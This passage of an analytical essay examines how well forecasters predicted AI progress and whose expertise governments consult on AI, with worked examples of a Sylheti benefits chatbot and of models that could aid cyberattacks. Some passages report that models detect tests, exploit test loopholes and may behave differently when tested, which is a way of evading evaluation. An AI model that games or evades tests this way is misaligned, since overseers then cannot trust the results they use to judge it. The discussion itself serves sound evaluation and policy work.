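The objection doesn't apply to open problems in mathematics, because there is no answer to copy. In November 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson announced on his blog, in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, that AI had settled a question he and Andris Ambainis had left open. The theorem says that, for yes-or-no questions about most random inputs, quantum computers can't succeed with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. The Quantum Insider reported that month that the system found the proof on the third day of a run. A program that checks proofs line by line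 has certified it, and human experts have worked through and understood it.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's recent progress. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, called the forecast "pure fantasy". In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville suggested that language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting, since they didn't seem good at producing insights near the frontier of knowledge. In August 2026, he wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) that this was clearly no longer true, citing their solutions to open mathematical problems.

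Bender could accept the proof and still deny that the system understood it, because her argument from form and meaning does not depend on mathematics being hard. The proof does count against the claim that such a system could only recombine what people had already written, whether that claim was drawn from her argument or another.

### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has more systematic evidence. In 2022 it held a tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, climate and biological weapons, and others were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of these concerned AI test results, and this is how probable each group had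 thought the results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

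An event with a 9% chance happens about one time in eleven, so a single row is weak evidence. If the four results were independent, the chance of all four would be the product of the probabilities in each column, about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 30,000 for the superforecasters. These figures overstate the mistake, because faster progress in AI raises the scores on all four tests together. The forecasters made something closer to one large mistake, about the speed of progress, than four separate ones. Both groups underestimated that speed, the experts by less than the superforecasters.

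Across all 38 questions in the tournament, experts in their own subjects and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Individually, neither group did better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the recent trend would continue. This is partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen. Both groups also overestimated progress in green technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. For example, the experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, but the actual cost was $7.50. The median of all the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's.

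AI researchers' own worst prediction was about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey that Todd describes. Their median estimate was that AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, in about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had estimated a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

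The experts on the monthly panel did better, though they disagreed widely. In 2025 the median expert in the survey by Murphy and colleagues gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium problems by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that a quarter of the experts put the chance at around 81% and another quarter at 30%.

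Todd thinks he went wrong partly by misreading curves. On many tests, scores rise by multiplication, so an improvement from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Suppose a score starts at 2% and doubles every six months. Someone who sees it reach 4% and expects 2 more points every six months will forecast 12% two and a half years after the start, when the actual score will be 64%. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems with checkable answers, Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

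The mistake continued into 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures the longest software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, counted in the hours a human expert would need. When the panel's survey opened on April 20, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. In less than three weeks, the record had risen by most of what the median expert expected over eight months.

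A model with an 80% success rate at three-hour tasks still fails one in five of them. Running the model many times helps when a checker can identify a correct answer, as with a proof, but not when a hospital gives patients advice that nobody checks before they act on it. Critics who said that language models couldn't do a particular task at all have mostly been wrong. Those who said that the models would do it unreliably have been right more often, though they rarely gave a failure rate and a date that anyone could check.

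Surveys about the distant future are less useful than these short-term forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. The respondents gave an even chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the estimate in a similar 2022 survey conducted before ChatGPT came out. They gave much later dates for when machines could take over every occupation. The two answers are inconsistent, because a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists such effects of wording among the known weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the possibility that optimists about AI are overrepresented in the sample.

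### Forecasts that were too fast

People who expected rapid progress have also been wrong, more often about AI's effects in the world than about its test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* evaluates predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030.

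| | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2%, or 24% after OpenAI's o3 model | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software repairs | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

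The forecasters predicted the mathematics results well, overestimated the software repair results, and were off by a factor of two or more on money and public opinion. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the next year about as accurately as those who expected them later. The Institute's tournament also showed no reliable link between short-term accuracy and views on the risk of catastrophe.

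The best-known forecast of fast AI progress is AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both worked on the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a change expected to take a year would take about eighteen months. They later raised the figure to about 75%. By November, within nine months of the first estimate, the scenario looked too slow on one important measure. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up AI research by an amount the scenario had placed five months later. They relied on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

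Famous individuals did worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website with no named author, had settled five predictions by September 2026 and marked four as wrong:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, on radiologists becoming obsolete by 2021
- Elon Musk on AI being smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on AI writing 90% of code in 2025
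- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025

The site picks the loudest predictions, so the success rate of one in five probably understates how accurate the companies' forecasts are. Todd found that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually happened in six to eighteen. They were too optimistic, but most other groups were too pessimistic by a larger margin. Company leaders also have products to sell and know about models that nobody outside has seen, which affects their forecasts in opposite ways. Hinton made a different kind of mistake, because he was forecasting what a profession would do with a technology. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or the size of the economy.

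### What nobody has scored

None of these checks groups people by discipline. The Forecasting Research Institute compares experts with superforecasters, Epoch AI compares people who expect human-level machines early with those who expect them late, and Todd compares superforecasters, AI researchers and company leaders. They therefore don't show whether linguists forecast better or worse than machine learning researchers. The AI researchers who answered "2054" were as wrong about mathematics as any linguist has been about grammar, but the two groups' failures are hard to compare. The linguists' failed examples come from essays and papers written to make an argument, while the engineers' failures come from surveys that asked them for numbers.

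Testing researchers' predictions would be fairly cheap. Michael and colleagues reached 327 active researchers with a mailing list, some flyers and a ten-dollar donation to charity for each response. A new survey could give linguists, NLP researchers, machine learning researchers and safety researchers the same twenty questions before the next large model comes out. Participants could predict, for example, whether the model will answer medical questions as accurately in Hindi as in English, or how often it will invent a reference. Their predictions could be checked within a year, and they would not have to define "understand."

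## Whose judgement governments seek, and how they could weigh it

Governments had to choose advisers before anyone had compared how well linguists, engineers and safety researchers predict what models will do. They have mostly asked people who build AI or who study its risks and regulation. Language researchers are a minority on the official lists that allow a count.

### The people governments have asked

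On May 16, 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the first of a series of hearings on AI by playing a recording of a clone of his voice reading a text written by ChatGPT. He had asked ChatGPT why it chose the themes in the text, and he read out its answer, which credited him with "a strong record in advocating for consumer protection and civil rights". He called this apparent reasoning "pretty impressive". The transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), lists three witnesses: Sam Altman, who ran OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience, whom Blumenthal introduced partly for his research on how people learn language.

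The next day a subcommittee of the House Judiciary Committee held a hearing on AI and copyright. The Society of Composers and Lyricists (SCL) lists five witnesses: a copyright lawyer, a songwriter, a photographer, the society's president, and the NLP researcher Christopher Callison-Burch. In *Understanding Generative Artificial Intelligence and Its Relationship to Copyright*, Callison-Burch (2023) showed the members a passage that GPT-3.5 had written about him. It correctly described him as a professor known for machine translation, but wrongly said that he directed a group at an institute that had closed years earlier. He explained that the model had learned to associate researchers like him with that institute, and that a likely continuation of a text isn't necessarily true.

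He also asked Congress to let developers keep training models on copyrighted work under fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without permission, and to consider paying for university research on large models. A legislator could reasonably give his account of false statements more weight than his view of copyright law, and remember when considering the research funding that he works at a university. He made his testimony easier to weigh by disclosing that he had been a visiting researcher at Google, had used OpenAI's models early, and had written parts of the testimony with ChatGPT.

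So one of the eight witnesses on those two days was a researcher on language technology, and another, Marcus, had studied language as a psychologist. It is difficult to extend the count because witness lists give job titles, not disciplines, and Congress held many more hearings. Chamber of Progress' *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023) covers 28 hearings from that year alone. Leach studied the six hearings that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024 in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), and found that the 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Leach is openly critical of that industry, but anyone can check this finding against the witness lists.

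The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is an evidence review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, is a pioneer of neural networks who helped introduce attention. The contributors' list gives the institutions of the 33 other writers but not their fields, so they can't be counted by discipline. They include Rishi Bommasani, first author of the 2021 report on foundation models. The informal reviewers include Siva Reddy and Jackie Cheung, who both work on NLP in Montreal. AI companies also commented on drafts, but the writers decided what went in.

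The European Commission has appointed a scientific panel of 60 people to help it enforce the EU's AI Act. At least two members work on NLP, Zhijing Jin and Dan Saattrup Smart, who runs a benchmark that tests models in European languages. The areas of expertise the Commission lists include testing models, cyberattacks and measuring computing power, but none concerns language.

The UN's scientific panel on AI is easier to count, because the UN's *Panel Members* includes a short biography of each of the 40 members. Two of the biographies mention research on language. Martha Palmer, a computational linguist at the University of Colorado, won the ACL's lifetime achievement award in 2023, and Anna Korhonen leads research on "language AI" at Cambridge. Two others describe closely related work. Vukosi Marivate co-founded Masakhane, a network of researchers on African languages, and Leslie Teo leads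 work on an LLM for Southeast Asia. Language researchers therefore make up 5% of the panel, or 10% if Marivate and Leo are included. The true figure could be a little higher, because a biography of a sentence or two may leave out language research.

| Body | People | Researchers on language | Ties to AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two congressional hearings, May 2023 | 8 witnesses | 1 in NLP, and 1 psychologist who had studied how people learn language | Two witnesses worked for developers |
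| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | 33 writers and the chair | List gives no fields | Companies comment on drafts |
| EU scientific panel | 60 | At least 2 | No job or contract with a developer during the term |
| UN scientific panel | 40 | 2, or 4 on a generous count | Members must disclose them |

The EU's rule, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), applies to the two-year term, so it allows former employees such as Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI. The UN panel includes employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, over 2,600 people applied for the 40 places. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the General Assembly appointed the panel on February 12, 2026, after the United States asked for a recorded vote.

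Unlike the UN panel, which can only advise, the EU panel has some power. If at least 31 of its 60 members agree, it can send the Commission's AI Office a formal alert about a general-purpose model. A member working on a task can also request information from the model's developer if 20 members support the request, although the AI Office can refuse it. The Commission can appoint members to evaluate a model on its behalf. On October 9, 2026, the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which people had lost control of models.

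In the United States, six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later, so the first auditors, whom the companies will have chosen, may have to rely on their own judgement of what good controls look like.

### Four groups with a claim to be heard

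Blumenthal's exchange with ChatGPT is a good argument for listening to people who study language. He asked it to explain a choice and treated the reply as an explanation. But a language model answers any question, including one about itself, by producing likely text, and the reply would have been equally plausible if ChatGPT had chosen its themes for some other reason. People normally assume that a fluent speaker means something and knows why they said it. Linguists study that assumption, so they are well placed to notice when it is wrong. They also know which small words, such as "not" and "unless", can reverse the meaning of a sentence while barely changing its form. Many work at universities and earn nothing from selling models.

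That knowledge is a poor basis for predicting what the next model will be unable to do, as several failed predictions have shown. Language scholars also disagree about whether models learn. Leach, relying on *Stochastic Parrots*, writes that AI models only predict and do not "know" or "learn", however large they get. Callison-Burch had told the House that training teaches a model grammar, facts about the world and limited common sense. A legislator who read both would get opposite answers from credible academic sources. Leach's argument about industry influence doesn't depend on this claim, because companies can have too much influence over Congress whether or not their models learn anything.

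Developers have the best access to their models. Callison-Burch reminded Congress that OpenAI no longer disclosed what it trained its models on, and only a developer's staff see a model months before release. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models because their own tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Outsiders could hardly have given that warning in time.

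The same companies profit if the answer is reassuring, and outsiders can't check what they say about unreleased models. Leach cites another risk, which Schneider calls "innovation amnesia". If legislators believe that only people who fully understand a technology can regulate it, they will leave regulation to the technology's makers. The EU's ban on current employees avoids this but makes the panel depend on information requests that the AI Office can refuse.

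Some people would rather rely on test results than on anyone's credentials. Measurements have settled arguments that credentials couldn't, such as whether language models can learn verb agreement, and a minister can read an error rate without taking a position on what meaning is. The chief difficulty is that somebody has to choose the test. Adam Mahdi's group at Oxford found that a chatbot's scores on medical exams barely predicted how people fared when they asked it about their symptoms. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and that they exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability could go undetected.

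Leach illustrates the judgement of people a system affects with an example from the political theorist Langdon Winner. In the 1950s researchers at the University of California developed a machine that harvested tomatoes cheaply, but only large farms could afford it. An estimated 32,000 jobs disappeared. When an organisation representing farm workers sued the university for spending public money on the machine, many people dismissed the workers as opponents of progress. Yet the workers knew what it was doing to their towns, which engineers could not learn from counting the tomatoes it picked in an hour. Winner argues more broadly that people have the most freedom to choose when a technology is new, before they have invested money in it and formed habits around it, so asking them later is much less useful.

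The equivalent for language technology is to ask the speakers. *Linguistics and Language Models*, by Rogers, Schneider and colleagues, reports on a seminar of 40 researchers at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in July 2025. One working group recommended consulting communities before building products for their languages, and involving them in creating test data. Another noted research on German dialect speakers, some of whom don't want software to imitate the way they speak, which developers would probably not have guessed.

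However, the people affected often can't tell when a fluent answer is wrong. A woman asking a chatbot about a benefit can say whether its language sounds natural, but she is asking because she doesn't know the rules. Consultations also tend to attract people with time and confidence, who may not be typical.

### Choosing among experts who disagree

A legislator with no training in the subject can't simply check who is right. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, asks what evidence such a person could still use. He suggests five kinds:

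- the arguments each expert gives, including how well they answer the other side
- how many other experts agree
- what other experts think of them, including their credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track record

Goldman is cautious about several of these, because a novice may not follow the arguments and a well-coached witness can sound better informed than she is. Track records are more useful than they first appear, because a novice can often check a prediction without understanding how anyone made it. For example, someone who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether it happens on the predicted day.

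Agreement counts for less when the experts have influenced one another. Suppose that each expert is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and that at the start both answers seem equally likely. If three experts reach the same answer independently, the odds that they are right are

$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 12.7$$

to 1, or about 93%. If two of them simply took the third's word for it, the probability is still 70%.

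This matters for the official bodies, because their members overlap. Bengio chairs the safety report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. At least nine other members of the EU panel, including its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, wrote, advised on or reviewed the safety report. At least two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the report. These people don't necessarily adopt one another's views, and good experts are in demand. But if all three bodies agree, a government has fewer than three independent opinions.

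Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, ask when experience makes someone's judgement reliable. Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgement, and Klein had studied how fire commanders make good decisions under pressure. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the situation contains regular cues to what will happen and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Fire commanders and nurses often meet both conditions, while people who pick stocks don't. Confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel just as sure in situations that offer nothing to learn from. The same person can also be skilled at one part of a job and not another. For example, an auditor may be good at judging accounts but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. This unevenness matters when companies hire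 auditors for AI.

These tests give different results for the three questions that people ask about language models:

| | Whether a model understands language | How it produces its output | What it will do in a given use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an expert have a track record? | No, because no agreed event settles the question | Partly, if an explanation predicts what a change to the network will do | Yes |
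| Do experts get quick, clear feedback? | No | Yes for small networks, less so for chatbots | Yes, if someone records the outcomes |
| Who has the relevant experience? | Nobody in Kahneman and Klein's sense | People who run experiments on networks | People who test models in that use, and people who know the use |
| What is left to judge by? | The arguments | Experiments that other groups have repeated | Measured results and past forecasts |

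Decades of experience don't make anyone's intuition more reliable on whether a machine understands, because experts never get feedback showing that they were wrong. Counting experts doesn't help either, since surveys show that their opinions vary with region, field and definition. An outsider has to compare the arguments, and she can do some of this without technical training. For instance, she can notice whether someone who says that a model "only predicts the next word" can answer the objection that this doesn't settle what the model can do.

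When governments weigh an expert's judgement, credentials in linguistics or machine learning matter less than whether the expert has changed something inside a network and correctly predicted the result. At Dagstuhl, the working group on the goals of linguistic theory doubted, to varying degrees, that current interpretability methods are trustworthy. A regulator shouldn't approve a product based only on an explanation from these methods.

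Almost everything Goldman asks for is available on the third question, which is also the one ministers most often need answered. It helps to make that question narrower than "what will the model do?"

### A benefits chatbot in Sylheti

Suppose Britain's Department for Work and Pensions wants a chatbot to answer spoken questions in Sylheti about Carer's Allowance, a benefit for people who look after a disabled person for at least 35 hours a week and earn no more than a set amount. Sylheti is the language of north-eastern Bangladesh and of most British Bangladeshi families. Its speakers usually write in Bengali or English, so there is little Sylheti text online. A company offers a chatbot based on a leading LLM and reports excellent scores on a multilingual benchmark.

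The working group on low-resource languages at Dagstuhl gave several reasons to doubt such scores. Many multilingual benchmarks are translations, automatic scoring can be biased against some types of language, and both may leave out a language like Sylheti. Much research also prioritises written text over informal speech and ignores that many people use more than one language every day. A carer might well use the English terms "Carer's Allowance" and "part-time" in a Sylheti sentence.

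The minister might be inclined to ask whether the chatbot understands Sylheti. The department would learn more by splitting that into questions that different people can answer:

| Question | Whose judgement | Evidence to demand | Interests to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it correctly recognise what callers say? | Sylheti speakers of different ages, speech researchers, linguists who have described the language | Recordings of real calls, with mistakes in amounts and negations counted separately | Work for the supplier; hopes of a contract to collect more data |
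| Is the answer correct under the current rules? | Welfare advisers and benefits lawyers | Advisers mark answers without knowing whether a person or the chatbot gave them | Advisers whose jobs the chatbot might replace; officials with a savings target |
| Does the caller end up doing the right thing? | Researchers who run trials with the public, and carers themselves | A randomised comparison with the existing phone line and interpreter | Payment by the supplier; officials who have already announced the project |
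| What happens when the rules or the model change? | Engineers with access to the system, including independent ones | Tests with outdated documents mixed in, repeated after every update | The supplier, which may be the only party with access |
| What should it tell callers about itself? | Carers, and researchers on how people interpret language | Callers explain in their own words what the notice means | A department that wants people to use the service |

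The first two rows need different experts, and a single overall score wouldn't show which the department needs. Testers could put the same 200 questions to the chatbot typed in English, written down in Sylheti by a person, and spoken in Sylheti. If it answered 95%, 85% and 70% correctly (invented figures), the switch to Sylheti would account for 10 of the lost points and speech recognition for the other 15. Work on speech recognition would then help more than further training on benefit law. If the English score were low too, the problem would be the chatbot's handling of the benefit rules, which a Sylheti linguist couldn't fix.

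The fourth row is about how the system works, though in a limited way. Chatbots like this usually search a collection of documents and add what they find to the text the model continues. A group at Dagstuhl discussing memory pointed out that such a search can return facts in no particular order, some of them out of date or contradictory. In April 2025 the earnings limit for Carer's Allowance rose from £151 to £196 a week. A chatbot that found the old page would tell someone who earned £180 that she couldn't claim. The department can test for this error without explaining the model's billions of parameters. It can leave an old page in the collection on purpose and check the chatbot's answers, but only if its contract gives independent testers access to the system.

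Testers also have to look for rare, serious mistakes. Suppose that they make 300 calls and the chatbot never wrongly tells anyone not to claim. If it made that mistake in a fraction *p* of calls, the chance of seeing none in 300 would be

$$(1-p)^{300}$$

which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. So a perfect result is still compatible with an error rate of nearly 1%, or up to 200 people a month if the service takes 20,000 calls. The phone line makes mistakes too, so the department should measure both and decide before the trial how much worse or better the chatbot has to be for it to matter.

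If the chatbot wrongly tells someone that she can't claim, the mistake would be especially hard to notice, because she will probably never call again. Someone wrongly told that she can claim will find out when the department rejects the claim. The people running the service would therefore hear about only one kind of mistake, and Kahneman and Klein expect experts in that situation to become confident without becoming accurate. The department also saves money when people don't claim. An independent group should follow up callers who did not claim, and the organisation paying for the chatbot shouldn't choose that group.

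Finally, the department has to describe the system to callers. The organisers at Dagstuhl mentioned governments' concern that citizens will believe whatever language models produce, and one of the seminar's five questions was how scientists and the public should describe what the models do. No working group reported on descriptions for the public. The group that came closest revisited Bender and Alexander Koller's octopus argument. Its members complained that whenever a machine meets one objection to its understanding, a new one appears. They considered treating understanding as a matter of degree, depending on how well language corresponds to a system's internal representations, so that even a household cleaning robot could understand a little.

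That may work for researchers, who can say which representations they have found. On a benefits line, "this service understands some Sylheti" would be a bad notice, because callers couldn't tell which answers to doubt. "This is a computer program that only predicts words" is no better, because callers might dismiss correct advice. A useful notice would tell callers that the service is automatic and makes most of its mistakes about earnings, and give a number where a person can check an answer before they decide not to claim. Researchers on language could help to word it, and carers could show whether it works.

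### A model that may help attackers

A government deciding whether a company may release a model that could help with cyberattacks needs advice from people who break into computer systems for a living, people who defend them, and the developer's own staff. Sylheti speakers and benefits advisers have no special knowledge of cyberattacks, and most linguists have little. The official bodies are also better suited to this case. The EU panel has members chosen for their knowledge of cyberattacks. The 2026 safety report has a chapter on the subject but leaves out bias, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered.

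The evidence has to come from experiments in isolated networks, for example by comparing how far novices get in an attack with and without the model. If the model breaks into a realistic copy of a bank's network, that is strong evidence that it can, but a failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time, or the model may have behaved differently because it detected a test. The benefits trial has less of this problem, because calls from real carers are the best test and the department can keep collecting them. Nobody can release a dangerous model as a trial and then take it back, particularly if the developer publishes the parameters.

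Independent checking is also harder. Bengio and colleagues say there is more evidence of attackers using AI, but the security analyses they mention come from AI companies. A government can't publish a detailed test of how to attack a bank, so few outsiders can repeat it, and whoever runs it needs security clearance. Everyone involved may have a conflict of interest. The developer wants to sell the model, security firms sell more protection when people are alarmed, and an intelligence agency may want the ability to carry out such attacks itself. A government could reduce the problem by having two teams with different employers run the test separately and record their results before comparing them.
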